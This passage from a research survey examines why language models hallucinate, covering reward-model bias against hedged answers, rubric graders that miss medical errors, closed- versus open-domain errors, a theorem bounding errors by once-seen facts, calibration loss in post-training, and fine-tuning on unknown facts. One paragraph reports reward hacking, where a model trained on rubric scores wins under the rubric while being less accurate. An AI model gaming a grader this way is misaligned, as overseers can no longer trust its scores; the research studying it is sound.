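*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could identify accurate answers to 475 questions from real users. For each question, a model had to score the one accurate answer above three false ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Leading models succeeded on 67% to 87% of the questions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on the benchmark overall, succeeded on 84.6% and ranked a false answer first on the other 15% or so.

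The test is probably easier than real training. Two language models labeled the answers for accuracy, and the researchers kept a label only if both agreed, so an error that both missed could not count against a reward model. Some false answers came from models instructed to insert subtle mistakes. In real training, reinforcement learning also gives the main model many chances to find a weakness that shows up in one question out of seven.

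*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the same Skywork model, on plain answers and on the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored a wrong answer significantly higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Adding the hedge to the correct answer instead reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Neither lack of time nor missing knowledge can explain these results, since only the wording changed.

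*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had already found that reward models gave the same answer a higher score when it came with a higher stated confidence, whether the answer was good or bad. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. People's choices in the preference data were similar. They picked plain text slightly more often than text with words of certainty, and they tended to reject hedged text. The bias therefore seems to be more a dislike of doubt than a preference for emphatic certainty. That is worse for abstention, because an honest response to a question the model can't answer has to admit doubt. The human evidence is weaker, because the hedged texts also differed from the others in content, and some of them may have been worse answers.

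Fein and colleagues also found that they could remove much of the bias against hedging. They averaged each reward model's internal activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model's calculations. The reward models then scored plain wording higher on questions where they could pick the right answer, and hedged wording higher where they could not. The models therefore already contained some information about their own reliability, but the bias had masked it, a problem that more careful raters would not necessarily have fixed.

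### Rubrics and model judges

Much of this judging is now automated. Developers can have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and use the score as a training reward. Experts write some of these rubrics. For HealthBench, a medical test, a large panel of clinicians wrote the criteria for each question.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether rubric scores reflect medical errors. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, leaving the rest unchanged. On HealthBench and two similar tests, the most common result was a tie between the original and altered answers. HealthBench did best of the three, with 0.599 on a measure where 1 means the original always scores higher and 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the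 two. In one example, multiplying a dose by a hundred left the score indistinguishable from the original's.

Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, looked at 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. Because they were rating how serious the errors were rather than trying to find them, the reviews don't show how many errors doctors would catch unaided. The experienced programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study remain better evidence that expertise alone isn't enough. But the reviews do show that the mistakes the rubrics ignored were not all trivial. Reviewers agreed strongly about the importance of wrong doses and thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics registered least.

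The grading model may well know that the dose is wrong, but it awards points for the items on the list, and the dose isn't on it, so none of the three reasons for a human miss quite fits this case. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact that the error changed, but nobody can list every possible error in advance. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, added a separate fact check for this reason. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores beat its earlier version when graded by the rubric but lost to it when similar judges compared the answers without a rubric, partly because the rubric did little to penalise inaccuracy.

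A fact check by a language model can catch some of these errors, but it may also flag correct claims. Farrow and colleagues ran a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs where the rubric had produced a tie. It selected the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right.

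That ambiguity affects every detection rate for model judges. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reviewed statistical claims for problems, and all six criticised every valid claim as well. A reviewer that criticises every claim would get a perfect score if only detected errors were counted. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) used a stricter measure, which penalises both misses and false alarms, in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*. They asked models to mark the exact wrong words in realistic test sentences, and GPT-5.4, a strong model at the time, scored 52%. Niwa and colleagues found that all six models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details.

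Model judges also react to tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that hedges and words of certainty swayed every judge it tested, though the more capable judges were swayed less.

### Missing an error and causing one

The first premise holds up well for hurried raters. The second holds in a weaker form, since reward models catch some falsehoods and add a bias of their own. Neither result shows that hallucinations come from missed errors. In the experiments on misleading answers, RLHF barely changed how often the model was correct, and had a much larger effect on how many wrong answers people believed. The model was already giving wrong answers before any evaluator's judgement could have rewarded them, and evaluators were already accepting 30% to 47% of those answers.

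None of these studies tested whether a model trained on careful raters' labels makes fewer false statements than one trained on hurried raters' labels for the same questions.

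## Errors against a supplied text and errors about the world

Some answers are much easier to check than others, and comparing the two kinds is a rough substitute for comparing careful raters with hurried ones. A rater can check a summary against the article, but has to look up what PGGB stands for to judge an answer about it. If hallucination comes from errors that raters miss, training on their choices should reduce invented details in summaries more than false claims about the world.

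### What counts as each kind

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the usual definitions. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model is told to use only a supplied text but makes up information that is not in it. An open-domain hallucination occurs when a model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to any supplied text.

Other researchers make a similar distinction in different terms. The survey by Huang and colleagues separates faithfulness to the input from factuality. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if the input contradicts it or does not support it, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. An invented detail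 in a summary is therefore intrinsic in *HalluLens* but extrinsic in the later paper.

A summary that adds a true fact its source does not contain is harder to classify. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, found many such cases among nearly 18,000 answers that models had written from supplied passages, news articles and business records. A summary might name a local officer whom the article leaves unnamed, or an answer might say that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record does not include that information. Niu and colleagues label such additions as hallucinations even if they may be true, because models often get these details wrong. They also tag the additions so that other researchers can exclude them. Under OpenAI's definition, whether an addition is an error depends on the user's instructions. The officer's name is an error if the user asked for only the article's contents,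 but may be welcome if the user asked for background. Closed-domain rates can therefore count some true statements as hallucinations.

In the opposite case, a model accurately summarizes an article that gets a date wrong, so the summary is faithful to its source but false about the world. Myths raise a similar problem. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, includes the question of whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and a model that says yes may be repeating what it read in training. OpenAI's definition makes this an open-domain hallucination. Bang and colleagues would call it a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. Under either definition, a rater has to find out whether coughing works, so OpenAI's broader one suits a question about raters better.

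### Checking against a page

The contrast looks like a natural experiment because so much else stays fixed. The same raters compare summaries and answers to general questions under the same instructions, and their choices train the same reward model. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) quotes a comment that open-domain errors require "searches and information gathering outside of the session". Raters can check for closed-domain errors using only the supplied text.

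Errors against a supplied text still take some work to check. Niu and colleagues paid annotators with degrees in English, communications and similar subjects $25 an hour to mark errors against sources that averaged about 380 words. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers, but on only 78.8% of the exact passages at fault. Most of the errors were additions rather than contradictions. Additions take more work to confirm because the annotator has to read the whole source to be sure the added claim isn't there, while a single sentence can be enough to show a contradiction.

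Raters lose most of the advantage when the text is long and time is short, as happened to the evaluators who had three minutes to check a model's answer against a long passage.

### InstructGPT's results

OpenAI's raters worked with shorter texts. The average summarisation prompt in the InstructGPT comparison data was 424 tokens long, including the source, which takes a minute or two to read. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing the models, includes a results table that covers both kinds of error, with model sizes combined.

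| Measure | Base model (GPT-3) | Fine-tuned only | InstructGPT (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

InstructGPT made things up less than half as often as the base model on closed-domain tasks, as the missed-errors explanation predicts. But the fine-tuned model, which had only imitated example answers, did so even less often. Ouyang and colleagues put InstructGPT's rate at 21% instead of 17.2%, and either figure is more than double the fine-tuned model's. On TruthfulQA, fine-tuning alone did not help, while InstructGPT's score was nearly twice the base model's. RLHF therefore did worse than fine-tuning alone where raters had the source in front of them and better where they might have had to look something up, which is the opposite of what the explanation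 predicts.

This reversal is weaker than it looks, because RLHF did not start from the fine-tuned model in the table. OpenAI trained that model on the example answers 16 times over, but trained the starting point for RLHF on them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. It then added more pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Some of the extra inventions may be tendencies of the base model that this process never removed. Closed-domain tasks also made up 27% of the fine-tuning prompts but only 19% of the comparison prompts. Most of the example answers were very short, averaging 38 tokens on the prompts that contractors wrote, so a model that imitated them had little room to invent anything.

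The gain on TruthfulQA should also carry less weight. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scores overstated it. Human evaluators found a small but significant improvement, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The questions also aren't especially hard to check, since many raters will already know that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack.

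The closed-domain rate is also informative because it comes from raters' own marks, so a rater noticed every invention counted in the 17% or 21%. Raters from the same team, working with texts of similar length, could presumably have noticed such inventions during training too, so inability to check is probably not the main reason the inventions survived. A likelier reason is that OpenAI put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness only for the final evaluations, when it also told raters that a summary should not make up details missing from its source. The rate would not include inventions that raters missed during both training and evaluation.

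### Later models

GPT-4 fits the prediction better. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. But the two tests were quite different. OpenAI built the open-domain test from real answers that had drawn complaints about their accuracy, which probably made it harder, and GPT-4 did some of the marking on the closed-domain test. The two models also differed in many ways besides their human feedback.

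*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from Google, is the broadest recent comparison. It scored 15 models on answers based on a supplied document ("grounding") and on factual questions answered from memory. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Correct with a supplied document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
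| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |

Eleven of the 15 models scored higher with the document than from memory. Gemini 3 Pro and o3 were among the four that did better from memory, so errors against a source are not always less common than errors about the world. But the two scores depend heavily on how hard each test is. For the memory test, the researchers kept only questions that were difficult for a set of open-source models. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced the grounding test, which asks for long answers. Its documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

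Accuracy is also a poor guide to hallucination, because a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that makes something up. Bang and colleagues counted refusals separately when they put questions based on Wikipedia to 13 models from 2024. GPT-4o answered 53% of the questions correctly, against 32% for Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta. But GPT-4o hardly ever declined to answer, while Llama declined more than half the time. Their figures work out to false answers on about 43% of the questions for GPT-4o and about 12% for Llama.

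*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) scores models on 1,000 short questions, taking both correct answers and abstentions into account. The best model in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 55.6 out of 100. Developers have since released stronger models. The result shows that open-domain errors were still common after several years of RLHF, but not how many of them came from raters.

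### The text helps the model too

Even if closed-domain errors were always rarer, that would not show that raters' checking reduced them, because the supplied text that raters check against also gives the model the answer.

The FACTS scores suggest that this second effect is large. GPT-5 mini is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5. With a document it scored 11 points lower than GPT-5, and from memory 40 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4 points with a document and by 33 from memory. Each company presumably trained its two models on similar feedback, so the quality of the raters' checking is unlikely to account for such different gaps. The simpler explanation is that a small model stores fewer facts, which matters much less when the facts are in the prompt. (Small models may also decline more often when they have to rely on memory.)

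On TruthfulQA, the automatic scores for true and informative answers were 29% for the smallest InstructGPT model, 46% for the middle one and 69% for the largest. These scores are inflated, but raters' mistakes cannot explain the differences between them, because all three models were trained on the same raters' comparisons with the same reward model.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with a source, while raters catch 30% of false claims about the world and 90% of errors against a source. The model loses 1 point for a caught error and gets 0.3 for abstaining. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining in both cases, and the model is wrong 40% of the time from memory and 5% of the time with the source. If raters become careless and catch only 30% of errors against the source too, the model still answers and is still wrong 5% of the time,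 so the whole drop from 40% to 5% in this example comes from the information in the source.

Other rival causes would produce the same pattern. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, see no clear statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, since a system could compare each draft with the source and discard any that contain mistakes. Such a filter would need no human rater. Fine-tuning is also less likely to teach bluffing when there is a source, because the person who writes the example answer and the model that imitates it have the same text.

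### Separating the two effects

To tell these causes apart, researchers need material that is easy for the rater and hard for the model, or the reverse.

Errors in describing pictures are an example of the first kind, since anyone can see whether a description matches a photograph. Models still misread images. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a model described a mural well but said the artist's name was in white text when it was in black. Each of the 15 models answered between 22% and 65% of questions about images without a contradiction. If easy checking were enough to remove errors, these figures should be higher. But many of the questions also needed outside knowledge, such as the genus of a butterfly, and it is unclear how much human feedback on images these models received.

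Long documents are an example of the second kind. A current model can take in a hundred-page report, but a rater with a few minutes cannot. If hallucination comes from errors that raters miss, RLHF should remove fewer inventions, or add more, as documents get longer. If models make more errors on long texts for other reasons, the same rise should appear before RLHF. Niu and colleagues found an average of 0.29 errors per summary for the shortest third of news articles and 0.44 for the longest third. They found no such rise for the other two tasks. Even their longest articles were under 1,800 words, and they did not compare models before and after RLHF.

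A better experiment would keep the documents the same and change only what the raters see. Two copies of a model would receive the same long reports in full and train on comparisons of the same answers. One copy would train on the choices of raters who see the reports unmarked, and the other on the choices of raters who see them with the relevant passages marked. Any difference between the copies must then come from the raters' labels. If the second copy invents less, missed errors were part of the cause. If both invent equally often, raters were probably rewarding something other than accuracy.

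Measuring the outcome would take a lot of work, because someone has to find the errors that remain. Chen and colleagues warn that even very vigilant annotators can miss a subtle error in a long text. They collected as many as six labels per sample for their test, whose longest source has 94,000 characters. Researchers could avoid some of this work by inserting facts into the reports and asking about those facts, since they would already know the right answers.

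## False statements before any human feedback

Language models make things up before anyone has rated their answers, so raters cannot be the whole explanation for hallucination. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that had only been pretrained. They gave it the titles of Wikipedia articles created after its training data ended and had it write the articles. An automatic check found that the real articles supported about 52% of its claims on science topics and 33% on AI topics. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, since no article contains every fact about its subject.

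Mistakes in the training text cause some false statements, because a pretrained model can repeat a myth that appears often in that text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained model will state some falsehoods even if all of its training text is true.

### Writing valid text and recognising it

The proof compares writing valid text with the easier task of recognising it. It divides all the plausible texts a model could produce in some setting into valid texts V and errors E. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that its own distribution gives to E.

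Kalai and colleagues then use the model as a classifier that answers the question "Is it valid?" Half the items in its test are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If the classifier is wrong on a share err_iiv of the test, then

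$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more possible wrong outputs than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training distribution above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

Suppose the source of the training text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the model has seen only 800 of them. It has the names of the other 200 people but not their birthdays. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A calibrated model gives each birthday it has seen a probability of 1 in 1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people, or 1 in 365,000 each.

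That is just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the classifier accepts the 800 birthdays and rejects everything else, including 200 true statements. It misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the test and none of the other half, so its error rate is 10%. Doubling this and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum error rate of 19.7% for the model. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because 364 out of 365 dates it produces for the 200 people are wrong.

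The general proof works the same way. When the classifier rejects valid texts, a calibrated model must put as much of its output below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output there, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be errors. The classifier may also accept some errors. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of the model's output, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

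### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Suppose 80% of the training text lies above the threshold but 85% of the model's output does. Scaling down the model's probabilities above the threshold would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ, the gap between the two shares, equals the absolute slope of the loss with respect to this scaling. If the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, training should bring δ close to zero.

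A small δ is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything. The theorem therefore needs only something like the weaker requirement on a weather forecaster, that the predicted totals match the actual ones.

### Birthdays and country capitals

Nobody knows how many birthdays a model has never seen, but the number can be estimated from the training data. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Alan Turing devised this method, known as the Good–Turing estimate. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may remember the birthdays it saw once perfectly well, but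 their share of the data indicates how many it never saw.

The exact result contains corrections for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c (364 for a birthday). If δ is zero and N is 100 million, an sr of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18%. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is below 8%. No proof could raise the minimum much for all calibrated models, because Kalai and Vempala constructed a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once. The model repeats memorised facts most of the time and otherwise picks unseen statements at random.

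Country capitals are different because nearly all of them appear many times in the training data. The share that appears only once is close to zero, so the theorem sets no useful minimum error rate, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models that had no human feedback. They trained very simple language models on true records of films, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of about a half is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. False statements also increased with the share of facts seen once in small language models fine-tuned on synthetic biographies.

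Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. Late in the training of one small model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made it overconfident about those examples. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, the best reductions were only 8–10%, and they came from repeating examples early in training. Still, the experiment supports the theorem's conclusion that calibration leads to more false statements.

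### What the theorem does not cover

The minimum based on facts seen once applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as the meaning of PGGB, whose letters fit many phrases. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, contrast the publication date of *The Shining* with the fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754. A model can get the comparison right without having seen it, because the comparison follows a rule.

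Models also make errors that do not come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It processes text as tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. The first inequality applies to such mistakes because a poor model is also a poor classifier, but the share of facts seen once in the training data does not predict them. That share also does not explain invented references well, since most publications are mentioned in several places.

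The theorem also allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. It always produces the same text, which is above the threshold but rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the minimum falls to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a more useful example, a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. The paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are models that have only been pretrained.

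Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to prevent false statements, because a calibrated model produces that answer about as often as it appears in the text. People who write about someone's birthday usually know the date, so a model that imitates them will usually give one.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that produces statements absent from its training data will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data will not prevent this if the model keeps going beyond the data. Their proof, like Kalai and Vempala's, assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop that assumption, because a chemist can tell a promising formula from a random one. A model must go beyond its training data to discover anything, and when they trained models to propose materials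 and changes to DNA, a higher share of facts seen once led to more correct discoveries.

### Calibration before and after feedback

If pretraining produces calibrated models, a base model's probabilities should help predict its errors. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains the best-known evidence that they do. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence in its options closely matched how often options with that confidence were right. The match was much worse after post-training, which included RLHF. Yet RLHF also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, so a model can repeat fewer myths even as it becomes less calibrated.

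Those plots date from 2023, and companies have published little like them since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration figures in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer evidence therefore comes mostly from open models.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six such models on MMLU. They sorted the models' confidence scores into ten bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap grew from about 6 percentage points in the base models to 22 in the post-trained versions, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. Most of the increase in the gap remained when the researchers removed the chat format, so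 that part came from the training.

Multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of how well calibrated a model is on open questions, where it can phrase one answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 meant "Paris", the model's confidence in that answer was 70%. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, while post-trained models were often overconfident.

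However, base models are not calibrated on every task. Nakkiran and colleagues found them underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems step by step. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models were severely overconfident in mathematics even before answer-key training, and that this training increased their overconfidence.

### Which stage does the damage

Post-training covers several stages, and only some of them use raters. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also been through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They argue that this is because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, which penalises misplaced confidence,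 while preference training does not.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the same data. Fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO both made calibration worse. For DPO, the researchers took the preferred answers from the training labels and paired them with random wrong labels or, for mathematics and trivia, with empty answers, so nobody had to judge which answer was better. Preference training can therefore make a model overconfident even when no rater has missed an error.

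Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used 22,267 factual questions to follow Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, through its training. The table shows how often the model answered with at least 95% confidence, and how often those answers were wrong.

| Last stage completed | Questions answered with at least 95% confidence | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
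| Pretraining | 6.8% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 8% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 12% |
| Answer-key training | 28.5% | 13% |

A calibrated model would be wrong in no more than 5% of such answers. The paper's counts for the same models vary between its tables, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. Supervised fine-tuning also caused some of the overconfidence here, contrary to what Nakkiran and colleagues found for Mistral. Confident errors also became more common during answer-key training, which involves no raters. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise found that answer-key training raised accuracy but left models overconfident, while fine-tuning calibrated them much better.

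A model that never hallucinated would have to be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, so losing calibration is not bad in itself. The problem is that post-training tends to make models more confident instead. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this problem somewhat, because they force models to answer when they might otherwise have abstained.

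These results contradict the prediction that hallucination should be rare before human feedback. Raters' missed errors did not create the tendency to invent facts, though they may help it persist. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday spreads its probability over hundreds of dates, and training could teach it to say "I don't know" whenever that happens. The remaining questions are why feedback so often fails to teach this and why it can leave the model more confident in a single wrong date.

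## Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can push a model towards giving a specific wrong date even when every example answer is right. Suppose a contractor looks up someone's birthday and writes it into an example answer, but the date never appeared in the model's pretraining text. Training makes the model more likely to answer that question with that date. Memorising the date would do no harm by itself, but fine-tuning is useful because models generalise from examples to new questions, and this example teaches the model to name a specific date whether or not it has any basis for one.

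John Schulman made this argument in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the graph into answers. If the training set includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to report what it has stored. But if the set includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph doesn't contain *Solo*, the model learns to answer anyway. Schulman expected the same problem when one model learns from another's answers. He predicted that a small model trained to imitate ChatGPT would hallucinate more, because it has to reproduce facts that only ChatGPT has stored.

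Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and limited it to questions that a model must answer from stored knowledge. The argument does not apply when the model works from a supplied text or writes fiction. A reader objected in the comments that InstructGPT's fine-tuned model made things up less often than the base model or the RLHF model. Goldberg's distinction mostly resolves the objection, because those figures come from closed-domain tasks, in which the model works from a supplied text.

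Another reader raised the harder objection that fine-tuning, if it updates all of the model's weights, may add *Solo* to the graph, in which case the model learns a fact and not a habit of bluffing.

### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not already know. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

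They first tested which facts the pretrained model could recall. They put each question to it with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. A fact counted as unknown if all 170 were wrong, and as highly known if all ten of the most probable answers were right. For example, the model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, but it put Benedict, which is in Hubbard County, in Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere. Two further categories covered facts that the model got right some of the time. Of all the facts, 36% were unknown.

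The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, but how much it fell depended on the length of training. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. When training stopped there, a practice called early stopping, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them from the training set made little difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the set and did worse than a model trained on the known facts alone.

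A simple equation fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the fraction of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and u is the fraction that consists of unknown facts it has learned. If half of the set is known and half unknown, the equation predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all of the known half and none of the unknown half. Learning the unknown half as well lowers the predicted accuracy to 36.4%. The effect also appeared, at less than half the size, on kinds of question that were missing from the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are can cause errors about who founded a company.

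The average loss of four points is small, but some losses were larger. When the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known facts was still 96% at the early stopping point but had dropped to 56% by the fiftieth pass.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown and training was stopped early, the model declined about 41% of the test questions. Their figures work out to a drop in wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, and in correct answers from 43% to 36%. The new labels also prevented the harm from long training, since the model's accuracy on the questions it answered was the same after 50 passes.

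### New facts interfere with old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on open models. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on held-out highly known facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high throughout, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

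They then restricted which parts of the network could change. Attention layers carry information between words, and feed-forward layers seem to store many of the facts.

| What training could change | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95% | 78% |
| Everything, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 96% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
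| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Everything, with self-distillation | at least 93% | 91% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation let the model learn new facts while keeping the old ones. The researchers first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy of it. They then continued training on the full set and penalised the model when its output probabilities drifted from the copy's.

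To find out why learning new facts makes a model forget old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had realistic names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. If the model had run out of room for facts, the codes should have done similar damage. In a smaller test with 10,000 places, the researchers replaced parts of the realistic names with pieces of code. Forgetting increased with the resemblance to real names, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures and 10.3 for the unaltered names.

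Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a table that matches subjects to answers. Each subject has a vector k and each answer a vector u, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Learning that a new subject has answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by roughly

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

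where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The first product measures how far the lesson favours y, and the second measures how similar the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan too, because the model represents the two names similarly. If enough such lessons add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". A code has little in common with Milan, so learning its country barely changes Milan's scores.

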